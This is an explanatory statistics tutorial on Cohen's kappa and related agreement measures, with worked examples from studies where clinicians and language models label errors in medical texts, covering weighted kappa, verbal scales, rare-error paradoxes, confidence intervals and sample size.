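Under a simple model of guessing, a kappa of 0.63 means that the raters were certain about 63% of the sentences. The model assumes that they always agree on those sentences and guess on the rest at the rates in their totals. Out of 100 sentences, they would then agree on 63 + 37 × 0.595 = 85. Real uncertainty is unlikely to work like this. A clinician who can't decide whether an inference counts as an error may usually leave it unmarked, and a colleague with the same habit will agree more often than the model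 predicts. Other assumptions about how unsure raters choose labels lead to other agreement coefficients.

### Checking a published kappa

Readers can often recalculate a published kappa from a few counts. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 67 difficult gastroenterology cases to seven language models, four times each, for a total of 1,876 responses. Physicians checked every response against the medical record for fabricated details, such as symptoms or test results. They disagreed on 81 responses and finally judged that 685 contained hallucinations. The reported kappa was 0.906.

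1. The raters agreed on 1,876 − 81 = 1,795 responses, so raw agreement is 0.957.
2. The final hallucination rate is 685/1,876 = 0.365. The article does not give each side's own rate, so use this figure for both.
3. Chance agreement is then 0.365² + 0.635² = 0.536.
4. Kappa is (0.957 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.907.

This is within 0.001 of the published value. The second step is an approximation, but its error is small. If discussion changed only the disputed responses, the two sides agreed on between 604 and 685 hallucinated responses, and every possible split of the disputes gives a kappa between 0.904 and 0.909.

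The check would have been somewhat useful even without the 685. When two raters using two labels disagree on 4.3% of units, kappa cannot be higher than about 0.914, which it reaches when each rater uses both labels equally often. A reported kappa of 0.95 would have meant that either the kappa or the number of disputes was wrong.

The 0.906 appears to measure agreement between two pairs of physicians, although the article is unclear on this. Yang and colleagues describe it as the reliability of "two rounds" of hallucination analysis, which could mean that the same physicians labelled everything twice. But according to their methods, four physicians worked in two independent groups, and both groups checked all the responses. If the members of each pair chose labels together, they will have caught some of each other's slips, and two physicians working alone would probably agree less. The article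 also gives two accounts of how the raters' disputes ended. In the methods, two additional physicians decided them, while in the results the raters reached a consensus after further discussion.

The formula can also be solved for chance agreement. Two other physicians sorted 928 wrong diagnoses into five categories of cause and disagreed on 77 of them, or 8.3%. Their kappa was 0.859. From the disagreement version of the formula, 1 − p_e = 0.083 / 0.141 = 0.59, so chance agreement was about 0.41. Five equally common causes would give only 0.20, so one or two causes must have dominated. In the five models for which the article describes the main causes, "ignoring key clues" accounted for between 39% and 73% of the errors. A share of 55% would contribute 0.30 to chance agreement, and the other four causes could supply the remaining 0.11.

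### Ordered grades and weighted kappa

Severity grades have an order, but ordinary kappa does not use it. If one clinician calls an error minor, it makes no difference to kappa whether the other calls it moderate or major. In 1968 Cohen added a weighted version that gives partial credit when the two grades are close. Each cell of the table gets a weight between 0 and 1, and both raw agreement and chance agreement become weighted sums over the whole table.

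Suppose two clinicians grade 50 errors.

| | B: minor | B: moderate | B: major | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| A: moderate | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| A: major | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| B's total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

They gave the same grade to 32 of the 50 errors, so observed agreement is 0.64. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, so ordinary kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.44.

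Linear weights reduce the credit evenly with distance. With three grades, neighbouring grades get half credit, and a disagreement between minor and major gets none. Sixteen errors, or 0.32 of the total, got neighbouring grades, so weighted agreement is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. By chance, 0.48 of the errors would get neighbouring grades, so weighted chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60. Weighted kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

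Quadratic weights subtract the square of the distance, so neighbouring grades get three quarters of the credit. The same steps give a weighted kappa of (0.88 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.57.

Weighting does not always raise kappa. Two other clinicians could have the same totals and also disagree 18 times, but with ten of those disagreements between minor and major, compared with only two for the first pair.

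| Weights | Credit for neighbouring grades | Kappa with 2 minor–major disagreements | Kappa with 10 minor–major disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Linear | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic | 3/4 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Ordinary kappa is the same in these two situations, but quadratically weighted kappa is very different. Readers can't interpret a reported "weighted kappa" unless the paper names the weights.

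The effect can be even larger in real data. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients and neighbouring classes for another 64. One set of weights credited only exact matches, and another also gave full credit for neighbouring classes. For the published counts, kappa is 0.21 with the first set and 0.60 with the second.

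According to UCSF, any weights are acceptable as long as the same ones are used to calculate both raw and chance agreement, and most statistical packages use linear weights by default. Banerjee and colleagues say researchers should set the weights before collecting the data. Otherwise a team could try several sets of weights and keep the one that gives the highest kappa.

The default may also fit the clinical decision badly. Linear weights deduct the same third of a point for each step between Aali and colleagues' four risk grades, which run from no review to a rewrite. But a disagreement between optional and required review may determine whether a doctor reads the text at all, while one between no review and optional review may change nothing. A team could give no credit for the first disagreement and nearly full credit for the second, provided it explained why.

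Weights also work for unordered categories. Banerjee and colleagues give a psychiatric example, in which a clinician would consider it worse to confuse neurosis with psychosis than with a personality disorder. In the table of 100 sentences, giving half credit when one label is "fabricated" and the other is "contradicted" would raise kappa from 0.63 to 0.68.

### Verbal scales

Many papers describe a kappa value with a word. The most familiar scale, from Landis and Koch, starts with "poor" for values below 0 and "slight" for values up to 0.20. McHugh later proposed a stricter scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how consistently people classify blood-flow recordings, used both scales to interpret its kappas.

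| Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.21–0.39: minimal |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.40–0.59: weak |
| 0.61–0.80: substantial | 0.60–0.79: moderate |
| 0.81–1.00: almost perfect | 0.80–0.90: strong |
| | Above 0.90: almost perfect |

The kappa of 0.63 for the 100 sentences is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on McHugh's. The two radiologists in the error-labelling study described earlier had a kappa of 0.783 at one hospital and 0.850 at the other. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first value is substantial agreement and the second almost perfect; on McHugh's, they are moderate and strong.

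Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis example. The scale was awkward to apply even there, because the kappa for the Winnipeg patients, 0.208, falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair". Banerjee and colleagues note that researchers went on to treat the divisions as standards, and then suggest their own cut-offs, with agreement excellent above about 0.75, poor below about 0.40, and fair to good in between.

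McHugh sets a stricter standard because unreliable data in healthcare can lead to harmful changes in practice. By that standard, a kappa of 0.61 should not be called "substantial", and anything below 0.60 is inadequate. The concern is reasonable, but part of the argument treats kappa as if it were the percentage of correct data, so that a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60 means 40% to 50% of the data are wrong. On that reading, 37% of the labels for the 100 sentences would be wrong. The raters disagreed on 15 sentences, which shows only that at least 15 of their 200 labels were wrong.

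Sampling error makes the boundaries even less meaningful. In McHugh's worked example, with 222 observations, kappa is 0.85 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.78 to 0.92, which includes values from McHugh's moderate, strong and almost perfect categories.

### Judging kappa by the consequences of disagreement

McHugh also describes a laboratory study in which people and a machine looked for abnormal samples. They agreed on 94.2% of samples, with a kappa of 0.555. McHugh concludes that kappa does not give a laboratory director enough information to decide whether most patients were getting accurate results. The director would need to know which samples the people and the machine disagreed on, and what would have happened to the patients those samples came from.

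The same applies to error labels. In the table of 100 sentences, each rater marked 25 as errors, so both arrive at an error rate of 25%. But they marked only 20 of the same sentences, so an automatic judge that flagged exactly the sentences rater A marked would score 80% on both precision and recall against rater B's labels. These labels, with a kappa of 0.73, give a consistent error rate but would make it hard for a team to distinguish a good judge from a very good one.

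The content of the disagreements also matters. If the ten disputes about whether an error exists all concern phrases like "takes medication for hypertension", the team may only need a clearer rule on inferences. If they concern drug doses, one of the raters is missing errors that could harm a patient, and the team should find out why before using any of the labels. A kappa cut-off can't distinguish these cases, so it helps to publish the full table with a few examples from each cell. Readers can also use the table to calculate kappa with weights that suit their own purpose. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, complain that some studies leave out information that readers need to interpret the results.

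### Kappa never compares a label with the truth

Both p_o and p_e depend only on the raters' labels, so kappa doesn't measure whether those labels are correct. Suppose both clinicians had read the definitions of "fabricated" and "contradicted" the wrong way round. Some counts in the table of 100 sentences would move to different cells, but the diagonal would still add up to 85, chance agreement would still be 0.595 and kappa would still be 0.63. Yet if the clinicians were otherwise right about the 15 errors whose category they agreed on, all 15 would now have the wrong category. Cohen designed kappa for situations where "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments" (quoted in McHugh).

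Researchers nevertheless use kappa to justify treating one group's labels as correct. UCSF describes a study of puberty in girls that judged mothers' assessments against clinicians' examinations. UCSF considers this standard reasonable because agreement among the clinicians was excellent, with kappas from 0.94 to 1.00. But the chapter also warns that an imperfect standard makes the people being tested look too accurate if they tend to make the same mistakes as the standard, and not accurate enough if their mistakes are unrelated to it.

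Another study in the chapter tested whether doctors could assess seriously ill children over a video link. Observers at the bedside and observers on video agreed with kappas of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the sign. Two observers at the same bedside agreed with kappas in the same range. The researchers could conclude that video was about as reliable as a second person in the room, without treating any observer's assessment as the correct standard. A team could assess an automatic judge in the same way, by comparing its agreement with a clinician to the agreement between two clinicians.

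Researchers can also use kappa to compare a rater with reference labels, for example to check scan results against what surgeons found. Kappa is the same whichever set of labels goes in the rows, so even then it does not show which side made the mistakes.

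## Kappa with few categories and few labelled items

A "small label set" can mean few categories, few labelled units, or both, as in a yes-or-no check of 40 sentences. The number of categories affects the size of kappa because it affects how often raters agree by chance. The number of units affects how far a calculated kappa may be from the value the same raters would reach on a much larger sample.

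### More categories, higher kappa

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items. If they use two categories equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If they use five categories equally often, chance agreement is 20% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75.

Kappa also rises when the raters' skill stays the same. In the last two columns of the next table, each rater picks the right category 85% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random.

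| Equally common categories | Chance agreement | Kappa at 80% raw agreement | Raw agreement if each rater is 85% accurate | Kappa if each rater is 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.70 | 73.4% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.75 | 72.8% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.78 | 72.5% | 0.69 |

A kappa of 0.49 for "error or no error" and one of 0.66 for five categories could come from equally accurate raters. Assuming equal accuracy probably overstates kappa a little for long lists, since most people would find it harder to tell ten kinds of error apart than two.

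Error labels rarely look like this table, because most units are labelled "no error". In that case, dividing the errors into more types barely lowers chance agreement but gives raters more ways to disagree.

### Merging categories

The 100 sentences in the previous section show what happens. Both raters used "no error" for 75 sentences, "fabricated" for 15 and "contradicted" for 10, and their kappa was 0.63. If the team merges the two error types, the table becomes:

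| | B: no error | B: error | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no error | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| A: error | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| B's total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Raw agreement rises from 0.85 to 0.90, while chance agreement rises only from 0.595 to 0.625. Kappa is now (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73, although neither rater has changed a label.

Merging categories can also lower kappa. Overall, the raters disagreed on 15 sentences, 37% of the 40.5 expected by chance. They confused "fabricated" with "contradicted" five times, more than the three expected by chance, so merging those categories raised kappa. If the team only wanted to count contradictions, it could instead merge "no error" with "fabricated". That would remove seven disagreements, 31% of the 22.5 expected by chance. Because the raters made this distinction relatively well, removing it would lower kappa to 0.56.

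A team that tries several groupings after seeing the labels can therefore pick one that gives a higher kappa, just as it can with weights. It is safer to choose the grouping beforehand, based on the distinctions that the results will depend on.

### Detection and classification

The merged table measures only detection, meaning whether the raters noticed the same errors. Measuring classification requires using only the 20 sentences that both raters marked as errors.

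| | B: fabricated | B: contradicted | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fabricated | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| A: contradicted | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B's total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The raters chose the same type for 15 of the 20, so raw agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.49 = 0.49.

A single kappa for all three labels can hide much larger differences. Suppose two more pairs of raters label 100 sentences each, with the same totals as before and 14 disagreements per pair. Pair X disagrees only about the type of error, and pair Y disagrees only about whether there is an error.

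| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for all three labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Kappa for detection | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Sentences both raters called errors | 25 | 18 |
| Kappa for type among those sentences | −0.17 | 1.00 |

Pair X's labels give a consistent error rate but no usable breakdown by type, so these raters need better definitions of the two types. In Pair Y, each rater marks errors that the other passes, and rewriting those definitions would not fix that. The team could not tell from a single kappa of 0.65 which problem it had.

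The classification kappa leaves out every error that only one rater noticed, and those may well be harder to classify. The set of errors that both raters noticed will also differ from pair to pair, so each pair's classification kappa is calculated from a different set of sentences.

### How precise is kappa?

If the same two raters labelled another sample of sentences, they would get a somewhat different kappa. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. A simple approximation is

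SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) )

where n is the number of units. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above it. For raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of 0.50, kappa is 0.70 and the intervals are as follows.

| Units | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 to 0.76 |

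With 40 units, the interval ranges from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving its width takes four times as many units.

The same formula gives an interval of about 0.58 to 0.89 for the detection kappa of 0.73, which comes from 100 sentences. The classification kappa of 0.49 comes from only 20 sentences, and its interval is about 0.10 to 0.88. The raters may be worse at classifying errors than at detecting them, but these data aren't enough to establish that.

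Cohen's formula treats chance agreement as a fixed number, even though researchers estimate it from the same labels. Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, explain that Cohen considered this adequate mainly for large samples of about 300 or more. They call the formula a preliminary approximation and note that the statistician Joseph Fleiss and colleagues, who derived a better formula in 1969, found that Cohen's overestimates the variance.

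How far the simple formula's standard error is off depends on kappa and on how often each rater marks an error. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, tabulates the better formula for two raters and two categories. If each rater marks half the units as errors and kappa is 0.70, the two formulas give the same standard error. If each marks 10% and kappa is still 0.70, the simple formula's standard error is about 3% too large. If kappa then falls to 0.10, it is about 60% too large.

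Neither formula works well when a few labels decide the result. Suppose two raters check 40 sentences. Both mark the same three as errors, each marks one more that the other passes, and they agree that the remaining 35 are fine. Raw agreement is 0.95, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.72. If one rater changed a single label, so that one of the three shared errors became a disagreement, kappa would fall to 0.53.

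| | Both say error | Only A says error | Only B says error | Both say no error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3 | 1 | 1 | 35 | 0.72 |
| B passes one of the shared errors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 35 | 0.53 |
| B also marks A's extra error | 4 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 0.88 |

The last row shows a different change to the raters' original labels, one that increases their agreement. Changing one label out of 80 can move kappa from 0.72 to either 0.53 or 0.88. The simple formula gives an interval of about 0.35 to 1.10 for the original labels, but kappa cannot exceed 1.

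These intervals show how much kappa might vary if the same raters labelled other units. They do not account for the choice of raters, so even a narrow interval from 5,000 sentences could exclude the kappa that two other clinicians would get.

### One kappa per error type

Researchers often want to know which types of error raters disagree on, so they calculate a yes-or-no kappa for each label. For the 100 sentences, this gives 0.73 for "no error", 0.53 for "fabricated" and 0.56 for "contradicted". The overall kappa of 0.63 is the average of these three, each weighted by 1 − p_e for its own yes-or-no table, and "no error" gets almost half of the total weight.

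An average kappa can hide a category in which raters agree less often than expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends kappa to several raters and to categories arranged in a hierarchy, such as types of error below a general "error" label. In its worked example, the overall kappa is 0.692, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet in one of the five categories, the raters agreed on 77.8% of decisions, compared with 82.0% expected by chance, so the kappa for that category was −0.23.

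*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows how much kappa can vary between types of error. The study examined whether watermarking makes medical answers written by language models worse. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can use to recognise the text as machine-written. The language model Gemini-3-Flash served as a judge, checking the responses for several kinds of error. To test the judge, a physician labelled 500 of the same responses without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled them.

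| Error | Kappa, physician and judge | Kappa, judge and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reasoning from a false premise | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Corrupted language, such as a switch to another script | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Faulty format or ending | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Clinical scenario incompatible with the question | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Misread detail from the question | 0.44 | 0.48 |
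| Fabricated medical term (from counts) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Misspelt medical term (from counts) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Real medical term used wrongly (from counts) | 0.42 | 0.50 |

For the six yes-or-no flags, the physician's agreement with the judge ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. The last three rows were originally counts of errors per response, which the researchers converted to "none" or "at least one" to calculate kappa.

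Rieff and colleagues say the lower kappas are concentrated in rare, stylistic problems (format, corrupted language and spelling). This matches the agreement between the two models, which was 0.39 to 0.50 on these labels, but not the physician's results. The physician and the judge agreed fairly well on the stylistic problems and had their lowest kappas for misused terms and misread details, where a rater has to understand the medicine. Since only one physician labelled the set, it is unclear whether the judge was bad at these two labels or whether two physicians would also have disagreed.

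Rieff and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these kappas. If the physician and the judge each flagged 10% of responses, the better variance formula would give intervals of about 0.31 to 0.57 for misread details and 0.66 to 0.86 for confident errors. So 500 responses are probably enough to distinguish the lowest kappa from the highest, but not neighbouring values such as 0.60 and 0.66. The intervals would be wider if flags were rarer.

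Breaking agreement down by error type can leave very few answers to compare for each type. Farrow and colleagues had only nine pairs of answers for each type of injected error, so one changed verdict could move raw agreement for that type by 11 percentage points.

### When kappa is undefined

Asgari and colleagues reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, a random sample of 40 sentences has about a 55% chance of containing none. If it contains none, two careful raters would label every sentence "no error", which makes kappa 0/0, so a team should not report it as 0 or 1.

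If one rater marks a single sentence as an error and the other marks none, they agree on 39 of the 40 sentences, or 97.5%. Chance agreement is also 97.5%, because the second rater labels every sentence "no error" and so would match the first rater's 39 "no error" labels wherever they fell. Kappa is therefore exactly 0, the value expected from guessing, whereas it would be undefined if neither rater had marked an error.

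In both cases, the sample contains almost no information about whether the raters can recognise the same errors. The counts are the useful thing to publish: 40 sentences, with either no errors marked by either rater or one marked by A alone. The team can then label more text.

The problem also affects studies that calculate kappa separately for each note and average the results. Notes in which both raters found nothing have an undefined kappa and drop out of the average, although the raters agreed on them completely. Notes in which only one rater found something stay in with a kappa of 0. Pooling the sentences from all notes before calculating kappa avoids this.

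A category that neither rater uses is less of a problem, because it adds nothing to raw or chance agreement and so does not change ordinary kappa. But a study with eleven available categories may be reporting kappa for only the three that its raters used, and readers need the table of counts to see that.

Weighted kappa can change if software drops an unused grade. With linear weights and four grades of severity, a disagreement between the first and third grades gets one third of full credit. If nobody uses the second grade and the software removes it, the first and third become adjacent on a three-grade scale, and the same disagreement gets half credit. Credit for a disagreement between the third and fourth grades falls from two thirds to one half.

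### Sentences from the same note

The intervals so far assume that units are independent, but sentences from the same note are not. A rater who misses a patient's correction early in a call may mislabel every later sentence that depends on it, and a note full of borderline inferences will produce several disagreements. At the average length of Asgari's notes, a sample of 200 sentences would come from only about seven notes.

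Survey statisticians roughly correct for correlation between sentences in the same note by dividing the number of sentences by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sentences per note and r is the correlation. With seven notes of 29 sentences and a modest r of 0.1, the 203 sentences carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval for a kappa of 0.70 then widens from 0.60–0.80 to about 0.51–0.89. This value of r is invented, and a real study would have to estimate it.

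A more direct method is to resample whole notes, a procedure called the clustered bootstrap. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes the steps, which for a set of 50 notes would be:

1. Draw 50 notes at random from the set, putting each back after drawing it, so that some notes appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every sentence from each drawn note, with both raters' labels, and calculate kappa.
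3. Repeat this many times, perhaps 2,000, and use the spread of the results to estimate the standard error.

Resampling individual sentences instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* makes the same argument about scans, where one patient can have several abnormal findings. The clustering doesn't change the calculated kappa but does affect its standard error, so the method resamples patients and keeps all of each patient's findings. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, which evaluated answers from AI assistants, resampled whole conversations to get intervals for weighted kappa.

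The bootstrap can't make up for having too few notes. With seven notes, it only resamples those seven, and if just one of them contains errors, about a third of the resamples will leave it out.

### Choosing the number of units

A team can use Cantor's table to work out a sample size before labelling starts. The team needs to guess kappa and the share of units each rater will mark as errors. The table then gives a value Q, and the standard error of kappa is √(Q/n), where n is the number of units.

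If a team expects a kappa of 0.70 and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than 0.10 on either side, the standard error must be at most 0.10/1.96 = 0.051. If each rater marks 10% of sentences, Q is 1.481, so the team needs 1.481/0.051² = 569 sentences. Cantor also gives the largest possible Q, for teams that don't want to guess kappa.

| Share each rater marks as errors | Units needed if kappa is 0.70 | Units needed whatever kappa is |
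|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 385 |
| 30% | 236 | 412 |
| 10% | 569 | 851 |

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and kappa is 0.70, the required sample under the same variance formula is about 3,600 sentences. These would contain about 53 errors, close to the 57 in the plan for 569 sentences. When errors are uncommon, the precision of kappa depends more on the number of errors in the sample than on the number of sentences.

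Cesana and Antonelli point out that a sample size chosen this way gives the intended width only about half the time, because the observed kappa and label rates will differ from the guesses. They recommend increasing the sample size until the chance of getting that width is at least 80%.

Sample size can also be chosen to test whether kappa exceeds some minimum. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (Sim and Wright, 2005) has a widely used table for this, and *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa* (Bujang and Baharum, 2017) covers more combinations. Bujang and Baharum calculate that a study needs 133 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true kappa of 0.7 from 0.5 with two equally common categories, and 69 with five. If one of the five categories takes 80% of the items, as "no error" often does, the number rises to 191.

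Some of their figures are much smaller. Testing whether a kappa of 0.9 differs from 0 supposedly needs only two units if there are eight or more equally common categories. Bujang and Baharum warn that the formula can give extremely small samples. Cesana and Antonelli object to testing against 0, because agreement slightly better than chance has no practical use, and suggest using at least 0.4 instead. They also could not reproduce Bujang and Baharum's figures for three categories. For three or four categories of unequal size, the free CRAN package *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement* calculates the sample size from the expected kappa, the lowest acceptable kappa and the share of units in each category.

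All these numbers are for independent units. The team that needs 569 sentences will need about 2,160, from 75 notes, if it labels whole notes of 29 sentences and the correlation within notes is again 0.1. If it labels three random sentences per note, it will need about 680 sentences, but from 228 notes. Since the raters have to read most of a transcript to check even three sentences, labelling the 75 whole notes may be less work.

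## Rare errors, differing raters and the choice of agreement statistic

Two examiners who agree on 53 of 60 cases can have a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives both values for eye examinations that ended in a yes-or-no recommendation about breeding. For the lower value, the examiners agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once. The higher value comes from a rebalanced version of the data, with 27 agreements on "yes" and 26 on "no".

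Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, in *High agreement but low kappa*. They also described a second one, in which raw agreement stays the same but kappa rises because the raters use the labels at different rates. The two are known as the paradoxes of kappa. The first comes up constantly in work on clinical errors, because most sentences in AI-written notes contain no errors.

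### How rarity lowers kappa

For two equally accurate raters, kappa can be derived from their sensitivity (Se), which is the share of real errors they mark, their specificity (Sp), which is the share of sound units they pass, and the prevalence of errors (p). The derivation assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent given the truth, so one rater missing an error makes the other no more likely to miss it.

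1. Each rater marks a share q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of all units.
2. Both raters mark the same unit with probability p·Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)².
3. By chance they would both mark it with probability q². Subtracting this from step 2 leaves p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)².
4. They exceed chance by the same amount on units that both pass, so p_o − p_e is twice the result of step 3.
5. The disagreement expected by chance, 1 − p_e, is 2q(1 − q).

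Dividing step 4 by step 5 gives

κ = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

The table uses a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 throughout.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of a rater's marks that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 98% |
| 20% | 93% | 0.79 | 92% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2% | 96% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.27 | 31% |

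The raters are just as accurate in the last row as in the first, and they agree more often, yet kappa has fallen by about two thirds. The low value is more than an artefact, because the last column falls as well. If 200 of 10,000 sentences contain errors, each rater finds 180 of them and also marks 196 error-free sentences. Only 166 of each rater's 376 marks match the other's. A team that wants to test an automatic judge against these labels has a real problem, even with 96% raw agreement.

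De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, compare this to weighing people. Scales that are off by half a kilogram distinguish adults well enough but are unsuitable for newborn babies, whose weights differ much less. Kappa is also a relative measure, which depends on how much the units differ as well as on how often the raters make errors.

When errors are rare, kappa depends mostly on how often raters flag errors that aren't there. At 2% prevalence, halving these false alarms (raising specificity to 0.99) would raise kappa from 0.42 to 0.57, while finding every error (raising sensitivity to 1) would raise it only to 0.49. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) works through a more extreme case, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.95 and a prevalence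 of 1%. Kappa is 0.14, and a small gain in specificity changes it almost nine times as much as an equal gain in sensitivity. A team that trains its raters to overlook fewer errors may therefore see hardly any change in kappa.

The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful, because some errors are subtle and most people miss them. If both raters in the 2% row missed the same tenth of the errors, kappa would be 0.47 instead of 0.42, even though neither had found more errors. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) warns about such dependence. It also advises researchers to study reliability in a population similar to the one where they will use the measurement.

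Erdmann and colleagues show how much that advice can matter, using a study of chest signs in which physicians' kappa for one sign was 0.50. Physicians with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93 would produce that value if 10% of patients had the sign. If only 1% had it, equally accurate physicians would reach a kappa of just 0.10. These accuracies are illustrative, but a team that calculated kappa on suspicious-looking notes and quoted it for ordinary ones, where errors are rarer, would likewise report too high a value.

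Rarity also makes the estimate of kappa imprecise. In Erdmann and colleagues' simulations, two raters with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 labelled 200 units. The standard error of kappa was 0.02 at 50% prevalence and 0.22 at 1%.

### Raters who mark errors at different rates

The second paradox needs two pairs of raters. Each pair labels 100 units and agrees on 60.

| | Both: error | Only A: error | Only B: error | Both: no error | A's rate | B's rate | Kappa |
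|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Pair 2 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |

The raters in pair 2 differ far more about how common errors are, yet their kappa is twice as high. Part of the difference comes from the first paradox, because pair 2's agreements are more evenly divided between the two labels. If pair 2's 40 disagreements had split 15 to 25, as pair 1's did, its kappa would be 0.20. The rise from 0.20 to 0.26 comes from the one-sided disagreements. Raters with very different totals are less likely to agree by chance, so kappa subtracts less. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for a given raw agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar label rates.

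Pair 2's labels are more closely related than pair 1's. In pair 2, rater A also marked 25 of the 30 units that B marked, which suggests that the two notice much the same things and that A is stricter. In pair 1, A marked 45 of the 70 units that B marked, or 64%, barely more than the 60% of all units that A marked. But pair 2's labels cannot be used to estimate an error rate until the team decides whose threshold to adopt, and readers would see this problem only if the raters' separate rates were reported.

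Byrt, Bishop and Carlin put the effects of prevalence and bias on kappa into one formula in *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993). Their prevalence index (PI) is the share of units that both raters marked as containing an error minus the share that both passed. Their bias index (BI) is the difference between the two raters' rates of marking errors.

κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

Pair 1 has a prevalence index (PI) of 0.30 and a bias index (BI) of 0.10, ignoring signs, while pair 2 has a PI of 0.10 and a BI of 0.30. A larger PI lowers kappa and a larger BI raises it. When both are set to zero, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, which is called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK is 0.20 for both pairs.

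### Six statistics for one table

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, two medical adjudicators judged each of 114 sections of chatbot answers. Both found an error in 90 sections, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on 22. The last column of the next table shows what each statistic would have been if the adjudicators had labelled at random while marking 89% of sections as containing an error.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value | Value for unrelated labels |
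|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92 / 114 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 2 × 0.807 − 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.807 − 0.202) / (1 − 0.202) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Positive agreement | 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 22) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Negative agreement | 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 22) | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Raw agreement is how often a second adjudicator would give the same label. Positive and negative agreement give that rate separately for each label. When one adjudicator calls a section an error, the chance that the other does too is 89%, but when one calls it sound, the chance that the other agrees is only 15%. De Vet and colleagues prefer this pair of figures for clinicians, who usually have one label and want to know whether a colleague would confirm it.

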